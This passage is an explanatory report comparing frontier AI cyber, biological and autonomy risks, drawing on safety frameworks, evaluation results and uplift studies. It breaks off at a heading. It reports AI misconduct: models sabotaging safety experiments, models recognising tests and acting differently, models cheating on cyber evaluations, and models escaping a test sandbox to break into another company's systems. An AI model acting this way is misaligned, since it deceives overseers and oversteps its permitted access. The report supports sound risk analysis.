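# Comparing the cyber, biological and autonomy risks of frontier AI models

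## The three kinds of risk and the terms used to compare them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write text and software, answer expert questions and carry out long jobs with computer tools. The people who build, test and regulate them worry about many possible harms, but three get most of the attention. A model might help people break into computers. It might help someone make a biological weapon. It might also cause serious harm by acting on its own, or by speeding up AI research until people can no longer supervise it. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which of these should come first, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because "the most dangerous" can mean the worst, the most likely or the soonest.

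### Cyber, biological and autonomy risk

Cyber risk is the risk that a model helps people attack computer systems, or attacks them itself. An attack usually runs in stages: the attackers pick a target and look for weaknesses, use one to get in, keep their access, and then steal or destroy something. Suppose a criminal gang has two skilled members, who between them can manage one victim a week. If a model takes over the searching and programming, the gang is no longer limited by a shortage of skilled labour. It can attack hundreds of organisations at once, and several hospitals could lose their patient records on the same day. Part of this has already happened. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific review written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It cites a developer's disclosure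 from November 2025 that an intruder had used the developer's models to automate 80–90% of the effort in a break-in, with people stepping in only at the critical decisions.

Biological risk is the risk that a model helps someone make and release a harmful pathogen or toxin. A person with some basic training would normally give up when the laboratory work failed, but with expert help from a model in troubleshooting, they might persist and produce a known pathogen. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats this separately from a rarer and larger danger, in which a better-resourced team, perhaps including experts, creates a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Developers often put chemical weapons in the same category, but most of the discussion is about biology because a disease can spread.

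Autonomy risk is the risk that a model causes serious harm in either of two different ways, by acting outside human intent or by speeding up AI research beyond human control.

Misaligned action means the model pursues something its operators did not intend. Suppose a company lets a model write most of its software and run its safety experiments, with hardly anyone checking the work. The model tampers with the experiments' results, and the company, reassured by them, releases a dangerous successor. Anthropic's account of this scenario covers models with persistent dangerous goals, models that pursue such goals only in some situations, and models that make plain mistakes where the stakes are high. A model can therefore act this way even if nobody gave it a bad purpose. Bengio and colleagues describe a small experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay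 in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that fit its training perfectly but was not the intended one.

Automated AI research could be dangerous even if the models do what they are told. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, lists as one sign of the danger a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), sustained for several months. At four weeks per generation, a developer would replace a model before safety testers who need six weeks could finish examining it. Anthropic warns that such a speed-up could upset the balance of power within and between countries, even if people stay in charge of the models.

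Both risks are grouped under autonomy mostly because they come from the same ability. A model that can do weeks of technical work with little supervision can do AI research, and it also has the access it would need to spoil that research. The risks can also compound, since a misaligned model that builds its own successors can pass its faults on to them. Anthropic numbers them as its first and second "autonomy" threat models (a threat model is a stated account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where a model would help). OpenAI used to keep them together under the heading "Model Autonomy" but separated them in April 2025, partly because it measures self-improvement with different tests. There is a good case for separating them, because even a perfectly obedient research model could work faster than its supervisors can check, so evidence that models obey is not enough to show that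 automated research is safe.

Cyber and autonomy risks also overlap. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal hacking tests had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, treats the episode as a case of both dangerous ability and misalignment. The incident fits both risk categories, so anyone who ranks the risks by counting incidents has to decide where to put it. Lists of risk categories also differ. Anthropic's four categories of catastrophic risk in February 2026, for example, had no separate entry for cyberattacks.

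### Severity, likelihood and urgency

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, and likelihood is how probable the harm is. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the two, as is usual in safety engineering. Urgency is a separate term that covers how soon the harm could happen and how much people lose by acting later.

The most urgent risk may not be the most severe one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI-assisted attacks on hospitals are already causing 200 deaths a year and will continue to do so for ten years. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance, late in the same decade, of an engineered pandemic that kills 10 million people. The pandemic is far more severe, and its expected death toll is also higher, at 100,000 (1% of 10 million) against 2,000 from the attacks. But the attacks are killing people now, and more will die with each month of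 delay. If a government could prepare for the pandemic in a single year, it could sensibly deal with the attacks first and still be ready in time.

Two alterations to the example would change that answer. If stockpiles, vaccine plants and early-warning systems take eight years to build, the distant pandemic is already urgent. And if the pandemic's probability is one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, its expected deaths fall to 1,000, fewer than the attacks cause. Nobody has measured a probability like that, and much of the disagreement over how to rank the risks is about its value.

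Anthropic's assessment of sabotage by its own models illustrates the distinction between severity and likelihood. In February 2026 the company put the possible harm close to that of the worst risks it considers, but rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible" because it did not think its models had dangerous, consistent goals. By August it had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Such incidents are evidence about how likely harm is, but provide little evidence about how bad the worst case would be.

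Even the word "severe" has no fixed meaning. OpenAI's own framework defines it as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A bad ransomware campaign might meet the lower threshold and fall far short of the higher one.

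### Capability, propensity, uplift and marginal risk

Capability is what a model can do at full effort, with good tools and enough computing budget. A test that lacks any of these can underestimate the model. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on capability, since better tools or prompting may later bring out more.

Propensity is what a model tends to do without being told to. A model can have a dangerous capability without a dangerous propensity, or the reverse. A model that could break into a bank but only ever does what its user asks is harmless when the bank uses it but dangerous when a criminal does. Bengio and colleagues mention an early chatbot that showed an alarming propensity by threatening to blackmail, hack and ruin a user, but had no means of carrying out the threats.

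When a person misuses a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, the person supplies the intent, so capability is the main thing to measure. Misaligned action, according to Bengio and colleagues, requires sufficient capability, a harmful propensity, and a deployment that gives the model enough access to do damage. The need to assess propensity makes autonomy risk harder to test for, because models now regularly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently in deployment.

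Uplift is how much more a person achieves with a model than with only the other tools available. Researchers measure it by comparing groups. If 5 of 100 novices complete a difficult task with only the internet, and 15 of another 100 complete it with the internet and a model, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a threefold improvement. If 95 of 100 experts succeed without help, the same model can give them an uplift of at most 5 percentage points. Uplift therefore depends on both the model and the user, so a figure for novices cannot be applied to states or trained scientists.

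CSIS compares risks using ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes possible for a particular actor, and the ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it, including money, skill, materials and access. AI supplies some of what the actor lacks, but it may explain an experiment perfectly well to someone who still has no laboratory. CSIS warns that the height of the gate represents how difficult the harm is to cause, not how severe it would be, so a harm that is easy to cause can still be catastrophic.

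Marginal risk is the risk one model adds to what already exists, including other models. In the novice example, if a rival's model already on sale lifts their success to 14 in 100, the new model still gives an uplift of ten over the internet alone, but its release adds only one success in every hundred. Marginal risk is therefore a fair description of one company's contribution but a poor guide to the total danger. Ten releases in a row, each adding one success, would raise the novices' success from 5 to 15 in 100 without any single release looking important. Anthropic reports the marginal risk of its own models alongside an "absolute" figure, the risk if every developer had similar models and similar precautions. OpenAI addresses the same problem by judging help with biological weapons against the tools of 2021, so the comparison does not get more lenient as new models come out.

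### The time horizon

Capability is most often measured in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. Its 80% time horizon on those tasks is therefore 16 minutes.

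To measure a model's time horizon, testers measure how long experts take on a large set of tasks, or ask experts to estimate it. They run the model on the same tasks and plot its success rate against the human time. Then they fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that starts near 100% on the shortest tasks and falls towards 0% on the longest. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. The 50% horizon is longer, so a horizon means very little without its success rate.

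Sixteen minutes is a measure of the tasks' difficulty, and the model may need much less time to do them. METR, the research non-profit that popularised the measure, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes can also be more likely to succeed on some 16-minute tasks than on others. When METR looked at OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks close to its 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

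The number also depends on the token budget. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task, and acknowledged that this understates what models can do. The measure is good at showing change. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon of the leading models had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, 16 minutes becomes 64 in under ten months and more than two hours in a little over fourteen. By May 2026 two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had exceeded the trend and solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours. This is saturation, the point at which models score too high on a test for it to distinguish between them. METR likewise marks its own measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. For the strongest models, the time horizon is therefore better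 evidence that ability has grown quickly than of its current limits.

### Safety policies and capability thresholds

A frontier safety policy is a document in which a developer sets out in advance what precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of the commitments are voluntary, though a few governments have begun to write some of them into law. The policies are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards. For instance, OpenAI's policy requires strong protections against misuse before the company releases a model that can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Higher thresholds can require precautions while a model is still in development. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out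 that its Astra model had reached the highest threshold, "Critical", for cyber capability. Thresholds determine when a developer must act, but they don't measure the probability of an attack or the number of people one would hurt, so two models that cross thresholds in different domains may not be equally dangerous.

### Where the views divide

People who consider cyberattacks the most urgent risk point to the attacks already under way and how quickly models are getting better at them. Those who consider biological weapons the gravest risk point to the size of the worst case. Others rank AI acting on its own first, because a model that escapes supervision could undo the safeguards against every other risk. Some critics would put none of the three first. The ranking depends on how one estimates harm from a capability, whether test scores in biology and hacking can be compared, whether defenders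 can keep pace in each domain, and whether deaths, financial losses and the loss of human control can be measured on a single scale.

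## The case that cyberattacks are the most urgent risk

The case for putting cyber risk first is based more on timing than on the amount of harm. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Georgetown University researcher Lohn (2025) thinks AI may have some of its largest and earliest effects on hacking, because hacking is entirely digital. Lohn concedes that cyberattacks usually do less direct damage than nuclear war or engineered pathogens could.

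Hacking requires only a computer and an internet connection, while making a biological weapon requires obtaining materials and getting experiments to work in a laboratory. A model that can operate a computer can therefore do almost any part of a hacker's job.

Hacking is also easy to practise. Lohn points out that developers can produce useful training data from ordinary operations, from planned experiments, or by letting models play against themselves. Software can also grade the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its September model, includes a test called ExploitGym, which consists of 869 known software flaws. The model has to use each flaw to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret string that the machine has just generated, and a second model checks that the first did not take a shortcut. A developer can use the same kind of check to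 reward a model many thousands of times during training without grading any attempts by hand, whereas a biology experiment may take weeks to give one result.

Cyberattacks could also cause severe harm. Lohn argues that they can, in principle, lead to disasters in almost every other field. OpenAI prepares for three catastrophes: an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. People who call cyber risk urgent base their case on how quickly models are improving and on the attacks that criminals and governments already carry out with them, not on any of these catastrophes happening soon.

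### How fast the models are improving

AISI's May 2026 study is the main evidence on speed. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. Human experts were timed on more than a third of the tasks, and AISI used expert estimates of the time needed for the rest. The time horizons that follow are for an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

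In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. The horizon grows nearly threefold in a year at the slower rate and nearly sixfold at the faster one. Leaving out any one model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5 months, so it does not depend on a single release. AISI also calculated from METR's data that the horizon for software engineering had doubled every 4.2 months over roughly the same period.

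The newest models are harder to measure. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those six. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted the token limit. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. A larger set of long tasks might have included some that these models cannot solve, or some that are even easier for them. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a success does not always prove that a model has the skill the test was meant to measure.

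Those tasks each cover a small part of an attack. To test whether models can combine them, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network that takes 32 steps to take over. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit on the shorter tasks, and thought the models would probably do better with more.

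These were easy targets, however. The networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the model started with a foothold inside. AISI acknowledged that its results did not show how models would perform against defended, real-world systems.

An independent study by Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, found a similar rate of improvement. Lyptus tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the time horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. It rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model, to about three hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, measured this time at a 50% success rate with two million tokens per task. When Lyptus allowed ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon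 rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, so the lower limit had understated the model's ability.

The horizon estimates deserve less trust than the doubling times. An earlier study by the founder of Lyptus (Peters 2025, *extending cyber task horizons*) put the best models' 50% horizon at only 6 minutes in June 2025. To reach three hours by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, the horizon would have had to double about every seven weeks. Neither study found growth nearly that fast, so much of the difference probably comes from changes in method. The doubling times are much closer to each other, at about 5 months in Peters' first study, 5.7 in the later one and 4.7 in AISI's.

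### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" threshold

A doubling time does not tell anyone when a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI's policy tries to define that point. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, and turn them into working attacks of every level of severity, without human help.
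- It can invent and carry out a complete new attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a broad goal.

A "zero-day" is a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, so named because they have had zero days to fix it. A "hardened" system is a well-protected one.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Three and a half weeks earlier, the company had said only that it could not rule this out. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and the company released it two days later with stronger safeguards.

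Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated because Astra may have seen these flaws in its training data, so the result is weak evidence. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it discovered two zero-days and used them in its attacks.

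Two tests on real, widely used software, a hardened browser and the hardened core of an operating system, are more convincing. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some ordinary research tools, and let it divide the work among up to 64 helper agents. They watched for safety problems but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra defeated the operating system within 12 hours.

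Irregular, a security company that tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation, found a similar improvement but also some clear limits. The main test in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* has 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34.

| Difficulty predicted by Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol solved | GPT-6 Astra solved |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
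| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are not very reliable, since Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. But neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra was also barely better than Sol at evasion (getting past security defences), succeeding 52% of the time compared with Sol's 51%.

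This makes it harder to argue that Astra meets the definition, which requires success against "many hardened" systems. OpenAI has described only two such successes in detail, without naming the products. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in effort, because OpenAI's experts let Astra work for more than a day with a large team of helpers. "Fully hardened" may also be a stricter standard than "hardened". The Critical rating is reasonable given that OpenAI has seen more evidence than it has published, but outsiders cannot check all of that evidence. The dispute matters less for urgency, because Irregular still concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems, and attackers can choose a target with weaker protection.

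Astra and a later model have since done well against stronger defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports results from the institute's hardest cyber range so far. Zero Energy has tighter security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every run they completed, with no human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI first saw a model complete the much easier Last Ones only in April, and it admitted that the speed of progress had caught it off guard, according to an AFP report in Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*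 (2026).

The test was still easier than a real attack would be. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. No security team was watching the network, and an alert one might have caught Astra, given how little it had improved at evasion in Irregular's tests.

### What criminals and governments already do

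In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic investigators Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied how attackers used models, based on 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such factors together, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole score zero. A criminal who had built working malware but not yet used it would therefore count as no risk. Adding the marks instead gives such cases a score above zero. The drawback is that the score shows only how much attention a case deserves and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

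The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Most users wanted help preparing attacks, with 69% using the model to develop tools, mainly malware. Only 54 of the 832 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines within a network they had already entered. Those 54 averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Users' technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), which fits the argument that attackers no longer need much skill to get dangerous help.

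The rise from 33% to 56% is uncertain because Guru and colleagues selected accounts they knew enough about to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. The percentages describe only this sample, so they don't measure how many attackers use AI or how many people those attackers have harmed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) examines individual operations between December 2025 and August 2026. The company judges uplift by an attack's speed, scale and depth, and its cases include examples of each.

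One espionage group, whose methods and targets fit those of Russian state hackers, used AI mainly to work faster. It targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Normally, a group loses time rebuilding its malware once security software starts detecting it. This group had AI agents that monitored for detection and rebuilt the malware automatically. In one intrusion, the group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

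Criminals suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used AI to reach more victims. After breaking into one software provider, they stole the data of about 200 of its customers. They also collected login credentials for more than 40 corporate cloud systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Across the operations Anthropic investigated, people still chose the targets and looked through what the agents had stolen.

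These judgements of uplift lack a controlled comparison, because nobody ran the same campaigns without a model. Criminals were stealing data on a large scale long before they had AI, so some of this harm would have happened anyway. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical. However, the attackers in these cyber operations had access only to the company's less capable models, not to Mythos or Fable, its strongest. The cases therefore probably understate what a determined group could do if it obtained one of those two.

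Research with human participants supports the claim about unskilled attackers. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which people had eight hours to solve a set of hacking exercises with help from the best chatbots of August 2025. Both novices and people with technical training found the harder exercises very difficult. RAND now finds that people without any cyber expertise can solve all of them using AI agents that almost anyone can install. However, the exercises have no defender, and RAND warns that testing only attacks leaves out how much the same tools help defenders.

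### The warnings of June and August 2026

Governments have reached the same view of the timing. On June 22, 2026, senior cyber security officials from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security fixes faster, replace outdated equipment and rehearse for break-ins. They said that none of these measures was new, but that they had become urgent.

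CyberScoop's *five eyes alliance say advanced ai hacking models months away* notes that the alliance cited no classified sources or methods for the forecast. It also reports that the alliance expects advanced hacking abilities to be broadly available within the year, even if AI companies restrict their best models. That is plausible, because AISI estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones at cyber tasks by only four to seven months.

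Two months later, the industry issued its own warning. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others signed an open letter on August 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* carries the full text. The signatories predict that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated within months, and name hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. They say defenders have a "limited window" to use today's models to repair weaknesses that have built up over years.

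Delay is harmful because defenders have limited time to prepare before attackers get capable models. Suppose a hospital has a flaw in its patient records system. If it repairs the flaw this month, an attacker who gets a powerful model next spring won't find it. If the hospital waits until summer, the attacker may already have been in the system for weeks, and the repair won't recover the stolen records. Preparation therefore loses much of its value once capable models are widely available, even if each attack does only moderate damage.

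Neither document contains new measurements, so both are best treated as expert forecasts. Some of the companies also have a commercial interest, because they sell the models and security services they urge others to adopt. The government agencies sell no such products, so their agreement on the timing is more persuasive than the number of industry signatories.

### Objections and replies

Some people who take the threat seriously think it is misleading to call the change sudden. Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to the US Congress in June 2026, Meserole (2026) argued that the newest models' abilities followed a long-standing trend and should have surprised nobody. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test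 of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% in about a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos later scored 93%. Meserole saw the same steady progress in the discovery of previously unknown software flaws. An AI agent found one in a common database in 2024, researchers in Berkeley found 15 with AI in the spring of 2025, and Google reported about 20 that summer.

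AISI disagrees about the size of the latest step. It described the April 2026 improvement from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began, and both models substantially exceeded its earlier trends. The two sides are partly measuring different things. SWE-bench Verified tests general programming, and a percentage score has little room to rise once it passes 90%, so a large gain in ability can look small. AISI's time horizon can show such a gain more clearly, at least while AISI has enough long tasks to test. Meserole also testified six months before the results from Zero Energy.

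Even if he is right, a steady trend can still be urgent, because models whose time horizon doubles every five months will soon be able to do much more than they can now. Meserole himself told Congress that "the threat is real," and he was most worried about small operators in water, energy, health care and local government. Skilled attackers used to ignore many of them because the reward was not worth the effort, but automation reduces the effort.

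A sceptic could also look at the share of known software flaws that attackers exploit, which one might expect to rise if AI were making attackers much more dangerous. To use invented numbers, if AI helped researchers find 100,000 flaws in a year, up from 50,000 the year before, and attackers exploited 1% of them in both years, the steady share might suggest that little had changed.

But if the share stays the same while the total grows sharply, attackers exploit many more flaws. In this example they would exploit 1,000, compared with 500 the year before. Some of that increase might have little to do with attackers' use of AI, since every attacker knows where to look once a flaw is published. Still, if AI had mostly found flaws too trivial to exploit, the share would have fallen.

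Counts of exploited flaws also cover only one part of an attack. Anthropic argues that commentators focus too much on AI's ability to exploit flaws, and that the greater danger is that AI speeds up every stage of an operation. Several of the ShinyHunters break-ins started with stolen credentials, and an attacker who signs in with a stolen password may not need a software flaw. The counts also leave out how many organisations each exploited flaw exposes. Attackers might use one flaw against a single company or ten thousand, so the share could stay level while the number of victims climbs.

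## The case that biological weapons are the gravest risk

The case for ranking biological risk first is based on severity. A contagious pathogen spreads without further effort from the attacker, it can kill millions of people, and nobody can recall it after its release.

Suppose each infected person infects two others, and each round of infection takes five days. After 100 days, one case has led to about 2 million infections. Five weeks later, if nothing has slowed the spread, the total is about 270 million. If the disease kills 1% of the people it infects, 2.7 million of them will die. The attacker doesn't have to do anything after the first day, whereas criminals who steal data have to break into each new victim's systems, even if AI agents now do most of the work.

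Some malware also spreads by itself, and OpenAI's list of cyber catastrophes includes an attack of this kind. But companies can disconnect infected computers, restore them from backups and send one patch to millions of machines within hours. Vaccines take much longer to develop and deliver, and deaths can't be reversed. These differences are the main reason to expect the worst biological attack to be worse than the worst cyberattack.

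The argument applies only to diseases that pass from person to person. A toxin such as ricin harms only the people exposed to it, so an attack with it resembles a bombing more than a pandemic. Developers' policies and many studies put toxins and contagious viruses in one category, but a model's ability to help with toxins is weak evidence that it could help someone cause a pandemic.

The gravest scenarios involve a pathogen that is both lethal and easy to catch, but many deadly viruses spread poorly. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, gives the example of H5N1 bird flu. It has killed roughly half of the people known to have caught it, and almost nobody is immune, but it does not yet spread efficiently between people.

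### Who holds this view

Axios journalists privately ask almost every AI leader which risk worries them most. Nearly all name a pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly for anyone to stop, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Axios doesn't name the leaders, and it describes the scenario as plausible but not likely. Their answers are therefore better evidence of which worst case they fear than of how likely they think it is.

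According to Panjabi, Bill Gates warned in September 2026 that AI had crossed several dangerous thresholds that year, and he was most concerned about its ability to design a weapon that could kill millions. Soon afterwards Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the UN Security Council to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

On June 4, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Meta's chief AI officer and dozens of biologists and security experts, signed an open letter asking Congress to make suppliers check synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped to organise the letter, and the full text is in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories wrote that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions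 about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. They saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers that have held back would-be attackers will erode, but called the evidence about the present threat "genuinely mixed".

The letter does not rank biology above other risks. It says that support for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI, and one signatory, the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor, co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the August warning about cyberattacks, so their signatures on the June letter don't show that they consider biology the graver risk.

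### Known agents and new ones

Showing that AI helps novices with known pathogens takes different evidence from showing that it helps skilled teams with new ones. A new pathogen might spread more easily or escape existing treatments, but far fewer people could attempt to make one. Axios notes that engineering one still takes rare expertise, specialised equipment and years of failed experiments.

Researchers can test fairly directly how much a model helps people make known biological agents. They recruit novices, give some of them access to a model, and compare how many in each group can demonstrate the skills needed to make a known virus. They can use a harmless virus as a stand-in, and they know in advance what counts as success.

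It is much harder to test whether a model can help people create new agents. A trial would need experienced scientists, who are expensive and busy, and would have to measure whether the model helped them do something nobody had done before. Nobody could responsibly build a new human pathogen to check whether a design works. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how well experts plan with a model's help and whether AI can design viruses that are harmless to people.

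Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. A study that finds little benefit for novices is weak evidence that skilled teams would also benefit little, because a trained virologist can discard bad advice that would mislead a beginner. Researchers also can't tell from an AI-designed virus whether a beginner could grow one.

### Trials of writing and planning

The largest effects come from studies that used only written tasks. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a study in which non-experts wrote protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus from its genetic material. Participants who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, was 2.8 to 7.9.

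A 4.7-fold increase in odds is a smaller increase in probability. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 would give the other group a success rate of about 54%, less than three times as high. AISI marks protocols out of ten and treats a score below five as infeasible, because an essential component is missing. It tested only selected protocols in a laboratory to check the marks. The study is good evidence that models help people write better instructions, but it doesn't show whether those people could follow them.

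*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a benefit of similar size on tasks that people do entirely on a computer. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with technical backgrounds and some programming experience worked on longer coding tasks. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but still got only about 17% right.

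A newer study, which graded complete attack plans, had a less alarming result. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested a model for Amazon before its release by asking non-experts to plan simulated attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants in the biological part had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. Some had a model from the start, and others had only an ordinary search engine. Another group planned with the search engine on one day and revised their plans with a model the next. Experts who did not know who had used a model then graded each stage of each plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

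Gupta and colleagues looked for "material" uplift, a benefit both statistically significant and large enough to matter, and confirmed it only for radiological weapons. They confirmed none for biology, although experts sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as those written by an expert. The design is flawed because no group revised its plans without a model. People often improve a plan by returning to it, so the comparison between the two days probably overstates the model's benefit. That makes the lack of a confirmed effect in biology somewhat more reassuring.

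AISI's participants had to write one protocol, while Amazon's had to plan everything from obtaining materials to avoiding arrest. A model could greatly improve the scientific part of such a plan without making the whole plan much more likely to succeed. The two studies also used different models, so the task may not explain all the difference in results. An earlier RAND exercise with 15 teams also found no significant benefit in planning biological attacks, but it used models from the summer of 2023.

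Experts may gain more than novices. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic with 33 PhD-level biologists, the plans of those with a model averaged 0.64, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable.

### The laboratory trial

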